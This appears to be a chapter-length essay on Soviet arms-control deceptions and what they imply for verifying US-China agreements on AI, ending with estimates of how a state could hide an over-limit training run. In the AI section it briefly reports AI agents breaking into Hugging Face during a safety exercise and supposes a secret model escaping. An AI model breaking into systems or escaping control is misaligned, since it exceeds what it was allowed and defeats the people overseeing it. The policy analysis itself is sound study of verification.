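According to Leitenberg's CISSM slides, the Carter and Reagan administrations sent a total of six or seven démarches about Sverdlovsk. Soviet diplomats sometimes replied that the Americans were destroying détente. In 1988, after eight years of protests, Washington was still asking for a report that a Soviet official had mentioned at the 1986 review conference. A State Department cable in the Meselson Archive records that the embassy finally received two and a half pages. These were a longer version of the first Soviet answer. The cable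 also includes a complaint that Soviet officials were discussing the outbreak mainly with private American groups, and a request that they use official channels as well.

### Yellow rain

Iklé had warned that evidence of a violation must strike the public as authoritative and impartial. The evidence for the American charge that the Soviet Union was behind toxin warfare in South-East Asia did not meet that standard.

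From 1975, Hmong villagers, many of whose men had fought for the CIA in Laos, fled to Thailand and said that aircraft had dropped poison. Most described a sticky yellow liquid that sounded like rain when it hit the roofs. Cambodian fighters later made similar claims. According to Tucker's *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (2001), the Carter administration protested privately to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979, and took the matter to Congress and the United Nations after all three rejected the charge. In December 1980 the General Assembly voted by 78 to 17 for an investigation, but Laos and Vietnam refused to let the investigators in.

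In Berlin on 13 September 1981, Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies with three mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce. He announced that the United States had physical evidence, as a laboratory had found the toxins. An intelligence estimate of February 1982 said the evidence of the Soviet role was not scientific proof but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

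By then a scientist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, had seen under a microscope that a sample was mostly pollen. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Perry Robinson, 2008) reports that laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 samples and found the same in every one. American officials suggested that the weapon's makers had added pollen to help the toxins lodge in victims' lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in South-East Asia. She also found that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf, whereas a factory-made agent should have been much more uniform.

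Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild bees in Thailand, recognised the spots from a description as bee droppings. The pollen grains in them were hollow, as pollen is after bees digest its contents. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee specialist watched many honeybees, flying too high to see easily, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. Villagers in eastern China had mistaken similar showers for poison in 1976.

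The bees explained the spots but not the toxins that two university laboratories had reported. A US Army laboratory then tested more than 80 samples and Porton Down about 70, and neither found any toxins. Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins could have broken down in storage, which is possible, but the interviews gave the charge little support. Tucker reports that American officials had asked leading questions and let Hmong military leaders choose the witnesses. When a team from the State and Defense Departments questioned some of the same people again between 1983 and 1985, it found little or no confirmation.

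The defenders also asked why bees would single out rebel villages, since reports of attacks matched intelligence on military operations. Meselson and his colleagues answered that reports and samples appeared when American officials were visiting the refugee camps, which held people from the war zones. Some of the illness may have come from tear gas or other irritants used by Lao or Vietnamese troops, but Soviet toxin warfare is very unlikely. Ken Alibek doubted that anyone could have produced the toxins in quantity without his knowledge, though he did not know every part of the programme, and Leitenberg's CISSM slides state that the Soviet Union never produced them. The United States has not withdrawn the charge, although Robert Gates conceded in 1991 that the part about Afghanistan was false.

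The dispute weakened later accusations. Britain, France and Canada had supported Washington in public, Australia was openly sceptical, and most other governments that investigated said nothing. Roberts writes that many allies concluded they could not trust the United States to get its evidence right, and that some probably found it easier to argue about evidence than to punish anyone.

The Sverdlovsk charge lost credibility because the Reagan administration presented it together with the yellow rain charge. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the evidence for both largely discredited and complained that officials "mechanically repeated" the charges every year. It was right about yellow rain but wrong about Sverdlovsk. Outsiders had some excuse for treating the two alike, since the same government vouched for both and kept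 much of its evidence secret.

### The non-compliance reports

In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a public report on Soviet violations, the first of a series. His officials had little faith in settling such matters privately. One US defence secretary described the Standing Consultative Commission as "a diplomatic carpet" under which violations were swept.

The 1984 report stated as fact that the Soviet Union was violating its commitments on biological and toxin weapons, the encryption of missile-test data, and notice of large military exercises. It said the Krasnoyarsk radar was "almost certainly" a violation. Its charges were less certain on the deployment of SS-16 missiles, the testing of a second new type of missile, and nuclear tests above the 150-kiloton limit the two governments had agreed in 1974.

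The grades did not reliably indicate which charges were accurate. The hedged charge about the radar proved entirely right, and the Soviet Union apparently did have some SS-16s on duty. The unhedged charge about biological and toxin weapons combined a true claim about a secret programme with a false, or at least unsupported, claim about toxin use in Asia. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* made both claims in one sentence and referred readers to the yellow rain reports for details.

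Critics' strongest technical case concerned the nuclear tests. Analysts estimated the size of an underground explosion from its seismic waves. Waves from the Soviet test site lost less strength as they travelled than waves from the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Physics Today* that a failure to allow properly for this difference had led to overestimates of Soviet tests and incorrect claims of cheating. The administration had called a testing violation only "likely", but even that was too strong if Evernden and Marsh were right. Officials could fairly reply that Moscow might have settled many doubtful cases by admitting inspectors or sending its test data unencrypted.

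Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, criticized the debate from the other side. He thought it was lost in legal and technical trivia, and that Americans should ask what two decades of arms control had done to their military position. His complaint was close to Iklé's, since listing violations every year is not a response to them. Reagan did respond in May 1986, announcing that the United States would no longer keep to the SALT limits and citing Soviet violations among his reasons. American forces exceeded a SALT II ceiling that November. The decision gave Moscow a reason to worry about missiles and bombers, but it put no obvious pressure on Biopreparat.

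### The decision to keep Pasechnik's account private

Until late 1989 Western governments knew little about the Soviet germ programme. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas rates American intelligence from the 1970s as meagre and often dubious, and that from the 1980s as only slightly better. Western governments then gained a source in Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes and could describe the system from the inside. London and Washington now had a much stronger case than they had over yellow rain, but they chose not to publish it.

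President Bush did not raise the Soviet biological weapons program when he met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall fell. Hoffman notes that the two men were dealing with Germany's future and Gorbachev's waning power at home. When the American and British ambassadors delivered their démarche in May 1990, they said, in Leitenberg's CISSM paraphrase, that their governments wanted no public discussion and hoped to settle the matter quietly.

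Both governments favoured this approach, but the British pressed harder. Leitenberg describes them as "very tough" and opposed to reciprocal visits. He is scathing about Bush, who told Gorbachev he was "not sure" about the allegations and left the CIA's ten-page summary to others instead of going through it himself. This account of Bush depends on Soviet records and Gorbachev's book, and Gorbachev had an interest in making the American challenge sound half-hearted.

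Both governments feared weakening Gorbachev further. A public scandal could have helped his opponents, some of whom were running the programme, and might also have forced him to defend it.

The two governments also had much to negotiate with Moscow, including the Soviet consent they needed for German unification. Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement on chemical weapons on 1 June 1990, the day before Bush raised germ weapons with Gorbachev at Camp David. The CFE Treaty followed in November and START in July 1991. Two-thirds of the Senate had to approve each treaty, and proof that Moscow was breaking an earlier treaty on a huge scale would have given opponents a powerful argument.

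Protecting the source was a weaker reason for secrecy, because Moscow knew that Pasechnik had gone and within weeks was preparing for questions. Secrecy may still have made him safer, and Urban wrote in January 1993 that the British press had never mentioned his name. The memory of yellow rain may also have discouraged a public charge, which in early 1990 would have rested heavily on one defector.

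If Gorbachev ended the Soviet biological weapons programme, Washington and London would not expose it. He could close the institutes without a public confession and keep his reputation abroad. Washington does not appear to have made START conditional on ending the programme, although it had made the treaty conditional on dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar. The offer was flawed because both governments plainly feared publicity themselves, and Gorbachev could guess that they would not carry out a threat to publish while they still needed him.

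Britain and the United States came closer to making a threat after the Soviet Union collapsed. In their private letter of August 1992, Hurd and Eagleburger warned that the issue could undermine confidence in Russia's relations with both countries, and a few weeks later Russia agreed to the trilateral visits. Douglas Hogg, a British foreign office minister, told Urban that the West's options beyond political pressure were "limited".

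### Did publicity make the difference?

Michael Rühle, a NATO official giving his personal view in Asia Times, cites the Krasnoyarsk radar as proof that steady public pressure works if governments ignore Moscow's denials and counter-charges. Silence about Soviet biological weapons, by contrast, may have failed.

| Case and approach | Speed | Admission | Dismantling | Cost to other talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
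| Krasnoyarsk radar: public charge, later tied to START | Six years from discovery to admission | Full, by the foreign minister | Yes | The 1988 ABM Treaty review ended without agreement |
| Sverdlovsk: private question, public the next day | Thirteen years from outbreak to admission | By Yeltsin in 1992 | None; the military moved the work elsewhere | Small, since the invasion of Afghanistan had already soured relations |
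| Yellow rain: public charge | No result | None | Probably nothing to dismantle | Allies trusted American evidence less |
| Germ programme after Pasechnik: private protest | Visits after eight months, admission after about two years | By Yeltsin in 1992; Russia later went back on it | Partial; military institutes stayed closed | Small; CFE and START went ahead |

The table offers less support for public accusation than one might expect. Private protest got foreign experts into Biopreparat within eight months, while for more than three years the Soviets answered the public charge about the radar only by claiming that it was for space tracking. But a change of government explains much of the 1992 admission, and Roberts finds few cases anywhere of a violator returning to compliance without such a change.

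Public accusations had also failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme before Western governments tried private protest. American officials had accused the Soviet Union publicly since 1980, yet the programme grew. This was not a fair test of publicity, because their evidence was weak and they mixed it with the yellow rain charge. Pasechnik's account would have been more persuasive if it had been published in 1990.

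The physical difference between the cases explains more of why the West made a public accusation about the radar but protested privately about Pasechnik's institute. Anyone could compare the radar's position in a photograph with the words of the treaty, so the accusation did not depend on trusting the CIA. Satellite images could also show workers pulling it down. A photograph of Pasechnik's institute would have shown an ordinary building in Leningrad. If Gorbachev had promised to end the research, foreigners would have needed access to laboratories, staff and records to check, and even then scientists could have kept the knowledge and some cultures.

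Moscow also had less to lose over the Krasnoyarsk radar than over its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and had the Defence Ministry's support.

But the physical difference cannot explain why Washington applied less pressure over germ weapons. In the radar case it held back a treaty that Gorbachev wanted, and it could have done the same privately over Biopreparat until Moscow gave access to the military institutes. Bush would then have risked deep cuts in nuclear missiles, and perhaps Gorbachev's survival, for a promise about laboratories that he could not fully check. Given what he knew in 1990, it was reasonable to put START first. It was harder to justify signing it in July 1991 without more pressure, six months after his own experts had returned from Biopreparat more suspicious than before.

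## What the cases share and where they differ

Soviet deceptions lasted from a few months to 30 years before outsiders had solid proof of them. The table counts from the start of each deception. If the secret work was legal when it began, as with the Novichok agents, the count starts with the first misleading assurance.

| Case | Assurance or commitment | What Moscow hid or exaggerated | First outside suspicion | First solid proof and source | Admission | Years to proof |
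|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile claims | Public boasts from 1957 | Exaggerated a handful of long-range missiles | 1959, from the slow pace of tests | 1961, satellite, supported by an agent | None at the time | 4 to 5 |
| Cuba | Statements in 1962 that the arms were defensive | Medium-range missiles; short-range nuclear warheads | August 1962 | October 1962, aircraft (missiles only) | October 1962; 1992 for the short-range warheads | Under 1; 30 for the short-range warheads |
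| SS-16 missiles | SALT II pledge, 1979 | About 40 mobile missiles | By 1979 | After 1991, Russian accounts | Only in those accounts | 12 or more |
| SS-23 missiles | INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles passed to three allies | None known | 1990, East German announcement | 1990, while denying a breach | 2 |
| Reassigned army divisions | CFE Treaty, 1990 | Equipment relabelled as naval | None needed | 1990-91, Moscow's own claim of an exemption | None; compromise in 1991 | Under 1 |
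| Krasnoyarsk radar | ABM Treaty, 1972 | The radar's purpose | 1983 | 1983, satellite | 1989 | 4 |
| Biological weapons | BWC, signed 1972 | The whole programme | 1980 | 1989, defector | 1992, later withdrawn | 17 |
| Sverdlovsk outbreak | Official story of bad meat, 1979 | A leak from a military laboratory | 1980 | 1992-93, epidemiologists | 1992 | 13 to 14 |
| Novichok agents | Announcement of 1987; later agreements | New nerve agents | 1991 | 1992, whistleblowers | 1994, in private; since denied | 5 (21 from the start of the work) |

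The table omits the encrypted missile tests because nobody hid the encryption, and the 1961 nuclear test preparations because the Soviet government itself revealed them within two months.

Cameras on satellites and aircraft exposed the missiles in Cuba and the radar, and showed how few long-range missiles Khrushchev had. It took human sources to expose the laboratories, much later. The date of proof is debatable in some cases. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a US State Department review of its own past findings, notes that in January 1993, after the Russian press had exposed the Novichok programme, the US government still said it could not judge whether the reports were accurate.

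### Bluffing, breaking and evading

Khrushchev's missile claims are the only case in the table in which the Soviets exaggerated their strength. To expose the bluff, American analysts had to search much of a continent and find almost nothing, whereas a single photograph or defector can expose a hidden weapon. But a government that is bluffing, or only hiding weakness, needs secrecy as much as one that is cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 British Admiralty paper that opposed inspection because some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know.

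The radar and the biological programme broke treaties in force. The SS-23 transfers exploited a gap in a treaty, at least by Moscow's account, because the text did not mention allies. The army also exploited a gap when it moved equipment beyond the Urals before the CFE Treaty. No treaty covered the missile claims or the shipments to Cuba. Negotiators can close a gap in a text once they know about it, as they did for missile-test data in START I. Better drafting would not have stopped Biopreparat, because the ban was already clear and members had no way to enforce it.

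Soviet officials also deceived their own side. Dobrynin and Bolshakov apparently believed their assurances about Cuba, and most Biopreparat staff were told a cover story. It is harder to establish how far up the deception reached. Smithson, citing Alibek's memoir among other sources, writes that in the winter of 1987 Gorbachev approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan to develop new biological agents and build two production plants. If that is right, he knew far more than Zaikov told him in his 1990 letter.

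### Did the commitments serve as cover?

A commitment serves as cover only if it makes outsiders less suspicious or slower to act than they would otherwise have been. The ABM Treaty had the opposite effect. Without its rule on where radars could be built, outsiders would have seen an ordinary military building in the satellite photograph of Krasnoyarsk.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest case for the claim. Even there, Soviet diplomats could cite their country's membership in response to accusations, but the accusations continued.

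Openness gave Soviet officials better cover when they could choose what foreigners saw, as they did at Shikhany in 1987 and with the list of sites for INF inspectors, which left out the SS-23s held by allies. Iraq later did something similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. Baker describes how, before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the facilities the agency's inspectors were visiting. Dozens of states afterwards accepted additional protocols, which let inspectors ask to visit undeclared locations.

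### What a declaration is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is violating a treaty. Of 100 such states, 20 would be cheating and 80 would be honest. If all 100 file the same declaration of compliance, the chance that any one of them is cheating is still 20 per cent.

Suppose inspectors visit all 100 states, catch 60 per cent of cheats, and never accuse an honest state. They catch 12 of the 20 cheats, which leaves 8 among the 88 states with clean reports, or 9 per cent.

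Hosts often insist on managed access, which limits where inspectors go and what they see. If this reduces the share of cheats that inspectors catch to 10 per cent, they catch only two of 20. The other 18 remain among 98 clean reports, or 18 per cent. A clean report from such a visit is therefore little better as evidence than a declaration, although it looks much more impressive. Matching one good inspection would take nine of these visits, and only if each gave inspectors an independent chance of detecting a cheat. If the host closes off the same areas every time, the later visits add almost nothing.

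People are misled by a commitment when they overestimate how hard it is for a cheat to make. An analyst might put the chance that a state is a cheat at 20 per cent, and assume that half of all cheats, but no honest states, would refuse to sign. Once the state signed, the analyst would lower the estimate to 11 per cent. If cheats sign as readily as anyone else, the estimate should have stayed at 20 per cent, and the violator benefits from the error.

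Obstruction of inspectors can also mislead, because honest states may have other secrets to protect. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that 80 per cent of cheats would obstruct inspectors. If 20 per cent of honest states would also obstruct them, obstruction raises the chance of cheating to 50 per cent. If 60 per cent of honest states would, the chance rises only to 25 per cent. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials made the mistake of treating Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because the United States was trying to organise Saddam Hussein's overthrow. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams.

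### How long a secret can last

Seventeen years passed between the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention and Pasechnik's defection. A secret with a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year has a 42 per cent chance of surviving 17 years (0.95^17). If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance of survival falls to 17 per cent. The Soviet programme could therefore have stayed secret that long without extraordinary skill or luck, but a single case cannot show which yearly figure is closer to the truth.

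The chance that a secret gets out in a given year depends heavily on how many people know it. If each person who knows has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it that year, the risk of exposure is about 5 per cent with 500 such people and about 10 per cent with 1,000. Layered cover stories limited how many people knew the truth in a programme that employed tens of thousands. The Soviet authorities also made each person less likely to reveal it. Smithson describes scientists living in closed cities that did not appear on maps, with only a handful of the most trusted allowed to travel abroad. Pasechnik defected during a trip to the West.

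### When states accept monitoring

Governments often do without inspections, even though inspections are much more informative than declarations. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model in which one state might arm secretly and another might monitor it. For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to use the information to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal.

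The first requirement, in slightly simplified notation, is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of keeping the deal, which a cheat loses when the other side finds out. W is the weapon's value to the cheat, V is what he would get if the deal collapsed, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the expected gain.

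Monitoring has to be closer when a state can arm faster. Suppose, ignoring cost and discounting, that the weapon is worth five times the benefit of the deal (W − V = 5S). If each period's effort has a 10 per cent chance of success, monitors must detect about 44 per cent of unsuccessful efforts to deter cheating. If the chance is 20 per cent, they must detect all of them.

The model assumes that everyone learns immediately when a state succeeds in arming. That is reasonable for a fleet or a tested nuclear weapon but wrong for Biopreparat, which developed weapons for years without the West finding out. If success stays secret too, detection depends entirely on monitoring, and cheating is harder to deter. But a state cannot use a weapon as a bargaining threat while nobody knows it exists, so the gain from cheating is smaller than in the model.

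Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring had no security cost, an acceptable level of it would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat, but in practice there usually is a cost. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) treats the trade-off between transparency and security as a feature of every agreement with monitoring, though its severity varies. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided it because battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, whom Britain would not accept.

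The INF negotiations show how changing the method of inspection can make a deal possible. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, Washington proposed inspections almost anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. In the second round, American officials designed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, which outsiders could see without much danger to the country.

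Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They classify 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Monitors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail in a "dead zone" of technologies with both problems. They place five there, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only significant agreement they find in the zone, and they consider it deeply flawed because members cannot verify it.

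Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but an inspector inside it learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why so many governments accept nuclear inspections. The classification is less convincing for chemical weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe place outside the dead zone because armed forces used them only for narrow tasks. They say the same of biological weapons. Both kinds of weapon depend on equipment common in civilian industry, yet only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so the technology alone probably does not explain the difference.

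Politics also affects the timing of agreements. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that rivals are more likely to accept intrusive monitoring when they become unsure of each other. A government sees no point in a deal if it is convinced its rival will cheat, and little need for inspectors if it already trusts its rival. Political upheaval in the rival country can weaken either belief. In late 1986 Katayev wrote an assessment of Reagan's troubles at home, while American officials were wondering whether Gorbachev meant what he said. The two countries signed the INF Treaty a year later.

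The earlier arithmetic supports her point. A clean report from the inspection that catches 60 per cent of cheats lowers a 50 per cent suspicion by 21 points, to 29 per cent. It lowers a 90 per cent suspicion by only 12 points, to 78 per cent, and a 10 per cent suspicion by 6 points, to 4 per cent.

### The deceptions nobody found

The average time to proof in the table is probably too short, because the table includes only deceptions that somebody discovered. If the Soviet Union had kept ten secrets that each had a 5 per cent yearly chance of exposure, about four would have lasted longer than 17 years. The Soviet collapse exposed some long-kept secrets, including the short-range warheads in Cuba, but the Defence Ministry's biological files remain closed.

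Baker gives reasons to think few nuclear programmes have stayed hidden. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which they get only by telling others they have them. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. This reasoning is much weaker for biological weapons, because a member of the Biological Weapons Convention cannot announce them without admitting a violation.

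A list of deceptions also makes the Soviet and Russian record on treaties look worse than it was. Ford, a severe critic of Moscow, reports that between the end of the Cold War and 2020 it consistently complied with the agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, from START to New START, which took effect in 2011. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

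The main exception is the INF Treaty. By Ford's account, Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, probably by the mid-2000s, and flight-tested it from 2008. The United States raised the missile with Russia in 2013 and publicly called it a violation in 2014, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and they might not have caught the missile anyway, since inspectors visited only declared sites.

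A good record under inspection does not prove that inspectors caused it, because governments accept inspectors most readily where they have little to hide or already mean to comply. In the late 1980s Gorbachev's government destroyed its intermediate-range missiles in front of Americans while its scientists went on developing biological weapons. General honesty cannot explain the difference. Inspection may explain it, but so may the fact that Gorbachev wanted the missile treaty while the Defence Ministry wanted to keep its laboratories.

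## What the Soviet cases imply for reassurance about advanced AI

Since May 2026, the United States and China have been offering each other reassurance about AI. So far they have agreed only on confidence-building measures, and neither has promised to admit inspectors or limit what it builds.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first talks in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S.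 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list this. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange due that month.

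Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control. Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

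The military agreement therefore rests on one official's account of a conversation. Even if the account is accurate, "involved" is about as open to interpretation as Gromyko's "defensive" was in 1962, since a commander who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision.

The incident channel is more concrete, although the governments have not said who will staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) from one country breaking into computers in the other. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo adds that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies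 to report such incidents.

Like the hotline of 1963, the channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which both sides want. Governments are much less likely to use it to report an accident that exposes a secret programme. When American diplomats asked about the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, Moscow falsely blamed bad meat, and a government whose secret model had escaped would have a similar reason to lie. Silence on the channel could mean that nothing had happened, that the company involved had told nobody, or that the government was hiding something.

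The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary domestic pledge. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies had signed it, and that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. Even if the companies keep to it, the accord gives Beijing no right to question the auditors.

| Commitment | What the other government could check | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Whether officials meet | Whether what they say is true |
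| Incident channel | Whether messages get through | Incidents that a government hides or never hears about |
| Exchange of testing practices (expected by Bessent) | The documents it receives | Whether developers follow them, and which models they leave out |
| Human involvement in military decisions (described by Bessent) | Published doctrine, if any | The software and how officers use it |
| White House accord | Whatever the companies or auditors publish | Everything else |

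According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, 22 political leaders called in September for mandatory testing of models and for the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed the call.

### The Soviet record in writing about AI

Writers on AI governance often cite the Soviet biological weapons programme as a warning. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arms control and export control arrangements. It says that Biopreparat went undetected because the Biological Weapons Convention had no strong means of verification, and came to light only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. It concludes that AI agreements will need strong verification, possibly including short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring.

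Their recommendation is sensible, but the history is less simple than their account suggests. American officials had publicly suspected a violation since 1980, and Pasechnik added convincing evidence. Inspections alone would not have settled the matter, since the experts who toured Biopreparat in 1991 left with suspicions rather than proof, even with his description to guide them. Wasil and his co-authors also write that the Soviets prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile, but the evidence supports only one test with an older missile and some unfinished work.

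The paper gives two reasons why the United States rejected a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. Its summary says that Washington wanted to protect companies' secrets, while its case study says that Washington thought the measures were too weak to detect cheating. Both can be true, because inspectors may miss a violation if they are kept out of sensitive rooms and may learn trade secrets if they are let in. The problem is worse for AI, because the files an inspector would most want to examine are also the ones most worth stealing.

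In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker is more hopeful. He concludes that if governments prepare, they could make checking large AI projects no harder than the problems nuclear arms control handled successfully. They would need ways to check chips without exposing private data. They would also need to set up a verification system early, even if it is incomplete, with powers to close its gaps quickly once governments are willing. The nuclear record supports him where inspectors had a declared site to visit, but less so where weapons were kept at undeclared sites. States also usually reveal their nuclear weapons to deter others, whereas the owner of a powerful AI model might prefer to use it quietly, for instance to break into foreign computers.

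In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite the response to the Cuban missile crisis as a sign that a severe scare can lead rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. The crisis did lead to the hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within ten months. But neither involved inspectors, and the superpowers did not admit each other's inspectors to their missile bases until 1988.

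James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that international agreements on AI are premature. He sees no shared sense of danger and thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting technical limits. He also suspects that China might enter talks to slow the United States down, and says there is Soviet and Chinese precedent for this. His only example is Chinese, but Moscow did try to trade its illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk for limits on lawful American radars. The talks since May are weak evidence against his view that China is unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, because they have not yet produced anything.

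Lewis makes several mistakes about biological weapons. He writes that the United States "inadvertently" bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that it suspected of making them. The United States bombed the plant deliberately, in 1998, and suspected it of making an ingredient for a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon. He also says that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used sarin, another nerve agent. Japanese forces spread plague in China during the Second World War, and anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. These mistakes don't affect his argument about technical limits, which is the strongest part of the article.

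### Silos and laboratories

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for months in one or more data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that satellites could find these buildings from their cooling equipment and the heat they give off. To that extent, a data centre is like a missile silo or the Krasnoyarsk radar, which satellites could also find.

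A photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are doing, but negotiators could write rules that make this matter less, as the ABM Treaty's rule on location did for the Krasnoyarsk radar. An agreement on AI could require governments to register every data centre above a certain size, so that any large unregistered site would be a violation, whatever its use.

The results of AI development, like germ cultures, are easier to hide than missiles. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and someone can copy them onto a few disks. A better training algorithm may exist only in code and in the heads of a small team.

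A declared data centre could be converted to forbidden work, much like the Soviet mobilisation plants that made pesticides or medicines in peacetime. By changing only the software, an operator can use the same chips to serve customers during the day and train a forbidden model at night. Companies encrypt their data for ordinary commercial reasons, so a ban on deliberate concealment would probably need an exemption for existing practices, like the one in the SALT agreements.

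A list of national data centres would also leave out chips that a country's companies rent abroad, much as the Soviet list of missile sites left out the SS-23s. AsiaOne reports that in November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power.

A limit on the computing used to train a model would work rather like the lists of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would give inspectors something definite to check, but better algorithms could produce an equally dangerous model below the limit, just as the Novichok agents fell outside the lists. An AI agreement would therefore also need a rule about what a model can do, however it was trained, similar to the convention's general ban on chemical weapons.

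### How large a secret project would have to be

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations or more, about 50 times the figure Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful models of 2024. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a large run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. At that rate, 100,000 chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the limit in about 145 days. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.3 kilowatts, the site would draw 130 megawatts.

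The table shows how a cheater could make the same project less conspicuous. The hypothetical faster chip does four times the work of an H100 and uses twice the power.

| Equipment | Time needed | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s at one site | 145 days | 130 MW |
| 10,000 H100s at one site | About 4 years | 13 MW |
| 20 linked sites with 5,000 H100s each | 145 days, if the links are fast enough | 6.5 MW |
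| 10,000 faster chips | About 1 year | 26 MW |
| 10,000 faster chips, and an algorithm that needs a quarter of the operations | About 3 months | 26 MW |

A new site drawing 130 megawatts would be hard to miss. One drawing 13 megawatts would be easier to hide, because that is roughly what 10,000 American homes use and a large factory could plausibly account for it. A model that took four years to train would be out of date if everyone else had kept working, but not if an agreement had held them back, so the hidden project is most valuable when other states comply.

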